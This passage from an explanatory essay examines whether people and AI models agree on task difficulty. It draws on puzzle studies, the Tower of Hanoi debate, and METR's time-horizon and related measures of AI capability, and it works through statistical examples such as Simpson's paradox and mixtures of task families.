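- Minesweeper: use the numbers on the board to find a square that must be safe, or one that must hold a mine.
- Sudoku: find one empty square where a given digit can legally go.

People solved 90.5% of the puzzles and the models solved nearly all of them, so success rates are a poor guide to which were harder. Wang and colleagues therefore measured effort, using the median time of correct answers for people and the median number of reasoning tokens in valid answers for each model. They then correlated the logarithms of these figures. The table shows the average correlation for the three pairings of people with a model, and for the three pairings of one model with another.

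| Puzzles compared | People with models | Models with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Maze | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Rooks | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Minesweeper | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Sudoku | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| All 100 together | −0.51 to −0.32 | 0.76 to 0.88 |

Within a puzzle family, people and models largely agree on which puzzles take more work. The correlation between people and a model, averaged over the five families, ranges from 0.59 for GPT to 0.72 for Claude, about the same as between two models. On Sudoku, Claude's difficulty ordering correlates more strongly with the human ordering (0.76) than with GPT's (0.32), but both figures are very uncertain because there were only 20 puzzles.

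When all 100 puzzles are pooled, the correlation between people's solving times and the models' token counts turns negative, while the token counts of different models remain positively correlated. Arithmetic took people the longest on average, but every model used the fewest tokens on it. The models used the most tokens on mazes, which took people less time than the average puzzle.

### How both results can be true

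Suppose three arithmetic puzzles take a person 20, 25 and 30 seconds and a model 100, 125 and 150 tokens, while three mazes take the person 8, 10 and 12 seconds and the model 400, 500 and 600 tokens. Within each family, the person and the model agree perfectly on relative difficulty. Across all six puzzles, however, the correlation between log time and log tokens is about −0.84, because the arithmetic puzzles take the person longer than the mazes but take the model fewer tokens. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

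A simple formula produces the same pattern. Suppose that puzzle *x*, from family *F*, needs *n*(*x*) basic operations from any solver, and that each operation costs solver *s* an amount $c_s(F)$. The effort is then

$$\log D_s(x) = \log c_s(F) + \log n(x).$$

Within a family, the first term is the same for every puzzle, so all solvers rank the puzzles by *n*(*x*). Between families, the first term can reverse the order. This is like the bounded-error position, in which each solver's measure of difficulty stays within a constant of a shared value. Here the constant is too large for us to tell whether a given maze is harder than a given arithmetic puzzle. The formula also fits only roughly, since it predicts correlations of 1 within a family and the real ones are well below that.

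### Seconds and tokens

The agreement within families is better established than the reversal between them, because response time and token count measure different things. A person's response time includes looking at the board and entering the answer, while a count of reasoning tokens leaves out the work of processing the image. People may also take longer to enter an arithmetic expression than to pick one square. These differences are much the same for all 20 puzzles in a family, so they hardly affect the ordering within it, but they can make a whole family look harder.

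The conditions differed too. People could correct a rejected answer up to three times, while the models had one attempt, used a low reasoning setting, and were told to give the first correct answer that came to mind.

Two measures of difficulty can conflict even for a single solver. In *On the Perception of Difficulty*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues looked at ten images from an existing classification experiment and found that some were classified with the same accuracy but very different levels of confidence.

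Two solvers can use similar effort and still work in different ways. Every puzzle in Wang and colleagues' study had between three and eight correct answers. On a scale where 0 means always giving the same answer and 1 means giving every correct answer equally often, people scored 0.91 on Sudoku and GPT scored 0.02.

### Children and vision-language models

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite pattern when it compared 1,547 children aged 5 to 12, from Colombia, Canada and Germany, with 22 models that accept both images and text. The six tasks were mathematics, vocabulary, sentence understanding, reasoning about other people's beliefs, completing visual patterns, and mental rotation (recognising a shape after it has been turned).

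Tasks that were hard for children tended to be hard for AI models too, and the match was closer for larger models. Item difficulties for children came mostly from Rasch models, and those for AI models came from how often they answered correctly over at least ten attempts. Within a task, the correlations between the two sets of item difficulties were mostly positive but small. Children did relatively better than the AI models on addition and relatively worse on fractions. Children also found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, while the AI models did better with solid shapes.

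The two studies are less contradictory than they look. The correlation over tasks is based on only six of them, so a different choice of tasks could change it a lot. Even the best models agreed with the children less than two random halves of the children agreed with each other, mainly because the models were so good at vocabulary and so bad at mental rotation. Accuracy is also a poor measure of differences between items when scores are very high or near chance. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics item right, so there was no variation to correlate. Every model was close to guessing on mental rotation, where differences between items may be mostly chance. Response times and token counts can still vary when everyone gets the answer right, which may be why Wang and colleagues found more agreement within families.

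### Words, competition problems and sentences

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compares human and model difficulty on 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*. Players get seven letters and try to find as many words as they can that include one particular letter. For each word, the newspaper's site gives the share of 10,000 players who found it, some of them with hints. The rank correlation between human and model difficulty was between 0.28 and 0.42.

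The exceptions include "data", "loll" and "acai", which 83% to 91% of players found but 94% to 98% of the 39 model configurations missed. Tuck and Verma think the models rely too much on what English words usually look like. The models are unlikely to have missed "data" through lack of exposure, since it must be very common in any model's training text. People's success was also only 1.3 times lower on long words than on short ones, while small models' success was up to 71 times lower.

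Experts rate the difficulty of mathematics competition problems with human entrants in mind. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) compared these ratings with the results of people and six language models on 360 problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. Human scores followed the ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.80 in absolute value. The models' accuracy changed little across the three difficulty levels. The length of their answers and the probabilities they assigned to their own words also hardly followed the ratings, with correlations below 0.10.

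On two collections that covered a wider range of competition problems, some of these model measures correlated with the ratings at about 0.35 to 0.40. So the ratings contain some information about difficulty for models, but very little among the hardest problems. However, the six models were small or old. Weak solvers' results can vary little with the ratings because they can't solve most problems at this level, and stronger models' results might match the ratings more closely.

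The choice of difficulty measure can matter more than whether it comes from people or models. In *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026) studied 3,647 pairs of sentences from a standard test in which the solver decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or neither. Sentence length, rare words and complicated grammar barely correlated with how much human annotators disagreed, or with how hard BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 found the pairs to learn. But the pairs that annotators disagreed about tended to be hard for the models. This is partly because some pairs have no clear right answer, so annotators disagree about them and no solver can do well on them.

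### Two leading models, two orderings

Models don't always agree with each other about what is difficult either. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had engineers write 100 programming tasks for real software projects, and ran seven models five times on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, which is a statistical tie, but their scores on individual tasks correlated at only 0.42. On 14 tasks they differed by at least 40 points, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT ahead on six.

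Chance differences between runs explain little of this. Claude's scores on the same task typically varied by about 14 points and GPT's by about 7, so averages over five runs should be off by only about 6 and 3 points. Task selection probably matters more. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that were hard for current leading models, and leaving out tasks that everyone finds easy lowers a correlation. Each model also used tools in its own developer's style, which may have suited some tasks better than others.

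Some tasks were hard for all seven models, which scored between 2.3% and 2.7% on one that involved a compiler. On another task, about cancelling jobs in a queue, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much weaker model overall, averaged 75.6%. The grader for that task gave no credit to a solution that broke certain conditions, however good the rest was. With a more lenient grader, the same programming job could have been easier for Claude.

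### Is a longer solution a harder one?

Puzzles that come in any size seem to offer a simple way to vary difficulty. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a much-disputed paper from Apple, tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles of this kind. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, and was almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most were far from their token limits.

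Within each puzzle, versions that needed more moves tended to be harder for the model, but this didn't hold between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. In that puzzle, three actors and their three agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The model got no further than move 4 in the river puzzle, whereas in the tower with ten discs it often made its first mistake around move 100.

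Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large river-crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. They accept that computational complexity alone can't show which puzzles are harder for a model, and they use puzzle size only to compare instances of the same puzzle.

The paper drew several objections. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out that some of the river crossings were impossible, because a boat that holds three people can't get six or more pairs across. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those crossings from their analysis and replied that the models were already failing at three pairs.

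Lawsen also argued that the solutions for large towers were too long for the models to write out. But at about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 discs, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine discs. One model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long", which suggests that some failures came from deliberately stopping early. However, with eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, so stopping early can't explain all the failures.

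Lawsen's best objection is that the length of a solution measures the work of carrying it out, not the difficulty of finding it. A simple rule gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi. The full solution for 15 discs has 32,767 moves, but its length doesn't matter if a short program that prints it counts as an answer. When Lawsen asked several models for such a program, they were nearly always right, though the number of trials was small.

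Even a tiny error rate per move can also make accuracy collapse as a task gets longer. Suppose a solver gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, and no move is harder than any other. It completes a five-disc tower 97% of the time, an eight-disc tower 77%, a ten-disc tower 36% and a twelve-disc tower less than 2%. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this kind of explanation by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disc tower, with the discs' labels shuffled so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted an accumulation of small random errors.

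That account doesn't fit all of Apple's results. With a constant error rate, the first mistake should come at about the same move however many discs there are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs, but after move 100 with 10.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still had trouble with about eight discs or more. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with four or more discs, often making legal moves back and forth without progress.

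In river crossings, by contrast, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in about 200 moves with a boat for four, while the hardest crossings had only four or five pairs and a boat for three. This makes sense because the larger boat allows an easy method, which is to repeatedly take two pairs over and bring one back, so that nobody is ever separated from their agent. The smaller boat rules this method out and leaves few valid ways across. Random logical formulas are likewise hardest for many solvers where solutions are scarce, not simply where there are more clauses.

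Researchers still vary the difficulty of the Tower of Hanoi by changing the number of discs. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models up to GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles. It includes the Tower of Hanoi on the grounds that small errors compound as the solution roughly doubles in length with each added disc. All these tests predate the leading models of late 2026, so they don't show how many discs a current model can handle.

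### What could explain the pattern

Shared structure is the most natural explanation for agreement within a family. A maze with more turnings to check, or a board with more clues to combine, takes more work for almost any solver that goes through it step by step. People and models can use different methods and still agree, as long as the same features add work for both. This explanation works less well where a shortcut exists, as in the crossing with 100 pairs.

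The reversal between families could arise because basic operations take people and models different amounts of effort. Models do small sums quickly. People can follow a path through a maze by eye, but a model that reasons in words may have to describe it square by square, which takes many tokens. The effort data fit this explanation, but the evidence is indirect because nobody has measured the effort for each operation separately.

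Training data probably contributes too, as Shojaee and colleagues suggest for river crossings. Models from different families may agree on what is difficult because they learn from similar text. But familiarity with a word or puzzle isn't enough to make a task easy for a model. Models miss the word "data" in a spelling puzzle, and they make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi even when the prompt contains the method for solving it.

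Input format is harder to rule out. People and models both saw Wang and colleagues' puzzles as images, and models may have more trouble reading the walls of a maze than four numbers. In separate tests, reflecting a Minesweeper or Sudoku board changed which correct answers the models chose far more than it changed people's choices. Those tests measured choices, not effort, but they show that an image's layout affects models in ways unrelated to the puzzle's logic. Format affects people too, as the monster-and-globe versions of the Tower of Hanoi showed.

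Presenting the same mazes to the models as lists of open squares would help separate these explanations. If mazes then needed fewer tokens than arithmetic, the reversal would mostly come from the difficulty of reading pictures. If mazes still needed more tokens than any other task family, the models would be using the extra tokens to find the path.

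## What a shared difficulty scale for people and machines assumes

People and AI models tend to agree on which of two mazes is harder, but not on whether mazes are harder than arithmetic. Even so, the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon, puts tasks of many kinds on a single scale of human working time. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, defines it as the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Other researchers infer difficulty from models' results and convert it to human time, or give each item several difficulty levels instead of one. C-test ONE measures difficulty in bits, which could also serve as a shared scale, but no people have taken that test.

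### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 of these tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR had no usable timings for 29% of them, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

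Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve for the probability that the model succeeds on a task that takes people a time *t*:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}.$$

Here *h* is the model's time horizon, and the slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. If the slope is 1, the formula simplifies to *h*/(*h* + *t*). A model with a one-hour horizon then succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

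Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them separately at the same time.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Those figures are for tasks with checkable answers. METR also tried tasks that call for judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them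 useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How good a measure is human time?

The time horizon assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for models, and that tasks which take people the same time are about equally hard for a given model. The first assumption holds well over the whole range, from seconds to many hours, but the second doesn't. For a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the formula with a slope of 1 predicts success rates between 43% and 60% on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. But METR found that the agent always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

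Errors in the human times explain some of this. METR (2026) estimated in March that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task labelled as two hours could therefore really take 40 minutes. But METR also accepts that human time is a "very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model, and names this and the choice of tasks as the biggest sources of uncertainty.

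Equal steps in human time aren't equal steps in difficulty for models. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and fitted it to the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but it rose steadily outside that range. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. People can still rank models without equal steps, but the lack of them undermines claims that one improvement was twice as large as another.

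The formula can even give a better model a shorter horizon. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, then changed the model's results so that it succeeded every time on tasks under 15 minutes. The estimate fell to nine hours, although the tasks were the same. The original curve had been shallow because the model occasionally failed very easy tasks, and a shallow curve stays above 50% for longer.

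Human time also depends on whom METR timed. These people were skilled but new to each project, and someone who already knew the code might need far less time. The measured times also leave out failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for them lengthens models' horizons by 28–47%, because tasks that some people fail are longer than the successful times suggest.

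The horizon also depends on how the model runs. According to *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5.5 has a horizon of only about three minutes when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning. That estimate comes from 43 other benchmarks, so the different tasks may explain part of the gap between it and METR's much longer horizons.

### One horizon for two kinds of task

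Suppose a model has a horizon of 480 minutes on one family of tasks, such as debugging, and 15 minutes on another, such as using a computer by looking at the screen. Suppose also that both curves have the same slope and that a test mixes the families evenly at every length. The overall horizon is the time at which the two success rates average 50%. The curves are mirror images of each other on a logarithmic scale, so this happens at the geometric mean:

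$$\sqrt{480 \times 15} \approx 85 \text{ minutes}.$$

That is correct for the mixture but not for either family alone. With a slope of 1, the model succeeds on 85% of debugging tasks that take people 85 minutes and on 15% of screen tasks of the same length. A second model with the two horizons swapped would also score 85 minutes, but at that length it would usually fail the debugging tasks and complete the screen tasks.

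The gap in this example is realistic. When METR extended its method to other subjects in 2025, horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. METR expects horizons on all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

Agents' success rates also vary widely within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much its coding agents speed up the company's own work. Udinmwen's summary of the results, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), reports that the agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of the complex coding tasks for running trained models. Task length may explain part of that difference, since checking a run is probably quicker.

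In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the same data to argue against METR's chart. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. The projections convert scores on Epoch's index into METR's hours, so some of the gap could come from the conversion. But METR itself has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and when people judge the whole result instead of a program checking it. Most plausibly, both sets of horizons are roughly right for their own tasks. If so, Naam is right to object to applying METR's hours to ordinary research work, but that doesn't make the chart wrong about the tasks it covers.

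### Working out human time from models' results

Timing people is expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of work. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses which models succeed on a new task to predict how long it would take people.

They first fit the two-parameter model from item response theory to the successes and failures of many models on several benchmarks. This gives each task a difficulty *b*, estimated without any human times. They then take 170 METR tasks with known human times and fit a straight line:

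$$\ln(\text{human time}) = \text{slope} \times b + \text{intercept}.$$

Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time, so a task three units harder should take people between 11 and 12 times as long. To estimate how long a new task would take people, one needs only its difficulty for models and the fitted line.

On the METR tasks, the line explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, but errors on single tasks can still be large. If human times typically differ from their average by a factor of ten, the remaining 19% amounts to a typical error of about a factor of 2.7. The wide range of times also makes a high percentage easier to get, since almost any measure of difficulty can separate tasks that take seconds from tasks that take hours.

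Predictions for tasks outside the METR set are a better test. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition puzzles, Liu and colleagues compared their predictions with the time the first human team took. The predictions explained only 45% of the variation, but 92.3% of them were between half and twice the actual time. They were more accurate than those of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, whose estimates from the task descriptions were usually too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the predictions also rose with the rough time categories people assigned.

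This is fairly good evidence that people and models share a difficulty ordering over technical tasks of this kind. It doesn't cover the puzzles that no model solved, which Liu and colleagues left out because difficulty estimates for them would be unreliable. Those are the puzzles for which it would be most interesting to know whether people took a long time.

BRIDGE assumes more than METR does, because the line relating difficulty to human time has to stay the same for new kinds of task. Wang and colleagues' puzzles would be a hard test, because mazes took models more effort than arithmetic but took people less. If models' failures followed the same pattern on larger versions of these puzzles, BRIDGE would predict longer human times for the mazes than for the arithmetic, but the measured times would be shorter. The conversion from difficulty to human time would then fail for those kinds of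 puzzle, however well it works for software.

Liu and colleagues also used their method to estimate that horizons double about every six months, close to METR's earlier estimates. They present this as independent support, but it is only partly independent because METR's human times determine the conversion. Their straight line also conflicts with the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes. Both groups relied heavily on METR's tasks, so they disagree mostly about which curve fits the data.

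### Several demands instead of one difficulty

If a single difficulty score hides too much, each item could have several. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate items on 18 demands, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. For each demand, a written guide describes levels from 0 to "5 or more", with three sample items per level.

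One example is a psychological test in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. To say where Sally will look for the marble, a solver has to understand that she has a false belief. The question may be at level 4 for understanding other minds but is at level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and then agreed on common ratings. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. So the guides are clear enough for people and a language model to apply in much the same way, but this agreement doesn't show that the levels match what is hard for either of them.

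Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on a demand as the level at which the model succeeds half the time, using only items on which no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant items right. Adding 500 copies of the hardest items would lower that percentage to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3, because the success rate at each level wouldn't change. By contrast, adding more screen tasks to the earlier mixture would shorten the model's overall horizon.

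Comparing a solver's abilities with an item's demands can also explain a failure. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four demands and an item requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because of the second demand. Averages would hide this, because the model's abilities average 2.25 and the item's demands only 1.25.

Zhou and colleagues train a separate statistical predictor of success on new items for each of 15 language models, using the 18 demands and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. On items like those used in training, the predictors separate successes from failures about as well as the best alternatives, including fine-tuned language models, and their probabilities are more accurate. Their advantage is largest on tasks and benchmarks not in the training data. This is the most important result, because a list of demands is useful as a general scale only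 if it works on unfamiliar tasks. The test covered only text, and all 15 language models are now old.

Zhou and colleagues call their scales absolute because neither an item's levels nor a model's abilities change when other models take the test. But the guides reflect a human point of view. The group drew the list of demands partly from research on human psychology and wanted people to be able to understand it. One demand, volume, depends on the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs. Another is everyday knowledge, defined as what most people in a given society learn from daily life. The group did leave out some human categories that it considers less informative about AI, such as working memory.

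The scale's human point of view is a problem only if the levels fail to predict what models get wrong. For example, a model might reliably solve one set of items and fail another with the same levels on every demand. Such sets might be found in Spelling Bee, where nearly all the models missed "data", which requires no unusual knowledge. Researchers could add a demand for noticing letters, but they might need to add more demands after each such failure. With enough additions the list would fit any past result, so only predictions about new items can test it.

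The statistical models also differ between language models. Two solvers can therefore find the same item unequally hard, even when its 18 levels are measured perfectly. The levels describe the item in the same way for both solvers, but how difficult that makes it depends on the solver.

### What each view of difficulty permits

If difficulty is intrinsic, one line is enough for every task and solver. Debugging and screen tasks that take people equally long could still differ in difficulty, because human time might be a poor measure of it. But two models could not have the swapped horizons in the example, because that would mean one found the debugging tasks easier and the other found the screen tasks easier. If the ordering holds only up to a bounded error, one line is still possible, but it needs a stated margin and can't be used to compare items that are closer together than that margin.

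If each class of solvers has its own ordering of tasks by difficulty, people and language models need separate scales. They can share a scale only within task families where their orderings agree. A model would then have a horizon of 480 minutes for debugging and 15 minutes for screen tasks, but no overall horizon unless someone specified a mixture of tasks.

If difficulty is relative to each solver, a shared scale only summarizes past agreement among solvers' results. The safe way to describe a solver is with a profile that lists its results by kind of task or demand. One solver is clearly better than another only if it does at least as well on every entry and better on at least one. Otherwise, the comparison depends on how much weight each entry gets.

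These views can be tested one task family at a time. First, for people and models to share a difficulty scale, they have to rank the family's tasks in the same order, apart from measurement error. Second, people and models with equal overall success should do equally well on each type of task within the family, which is the standard check for differential item functioning. Third, any conversion from human time to difficulty for models has to work for tasks and solvers not used to fit it. METR's software tasks meet the first condition reasonably well, and BRIDGE's results on Cybench are some evidence for the third. The differences between kinds of research work at OpenAI suggest that the second may fail even within a single field. Claims about how much harder one task is than another also require the scale to have equal steps.

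### Forecasting with an imperfect scale

A difficulty scale can be useful even if it doesn't measure an intrinsic property of tasks. A map that gives distances in driving hours helps drivers plan, even though those hours don't apply to flying. Similarly, METR's time horizons help forecasters if the relationship between how long people take and how often models succeed stays stable for the tasks in question.

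Growth rates are more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. An error that is proportionally larger for longer tasks wouldn't cancel out. For example, the doubling time could be wrong if METR's strongest testers did the longest tasks, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

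Moderate changes to the tasks have also had little effect on the results. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error, though those margins are wide. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, cuts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven.

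A forecast made on one set of tasks can be hard to score on another. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. The November estimate of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, but it comes from new and harder tasks, so it doesn't settle whether that prediction was right.

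In the two-family example with a slope of 1, raising the share of debugging tasks from half to three quarters lengthens the same model's overall horizon from 85 minutes to 260, and lowering the share to a quarter shortens it to 28. Even when the mixture is fixed, the overall horizon can be misleading if progress is uneven. With an even split, if the debugging horizon doubles to 960 minutes and the other stays at 15, the overall horizon rises from 85 minutes to 120, which understates the progress on debugging and implies progress on the other family when there was none.

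A forecaster who knows the horizon and slope for each family can calculate the overall figure for any new mixture. The overall figure of 85 minutes isn't enough on its own, because a model with horizons of 240 and 30 minutes has the same figure in an even mixture. If debugging tasks made up three quarters of the mixture, that model's horizon would be about 152 minutes instead of 260.
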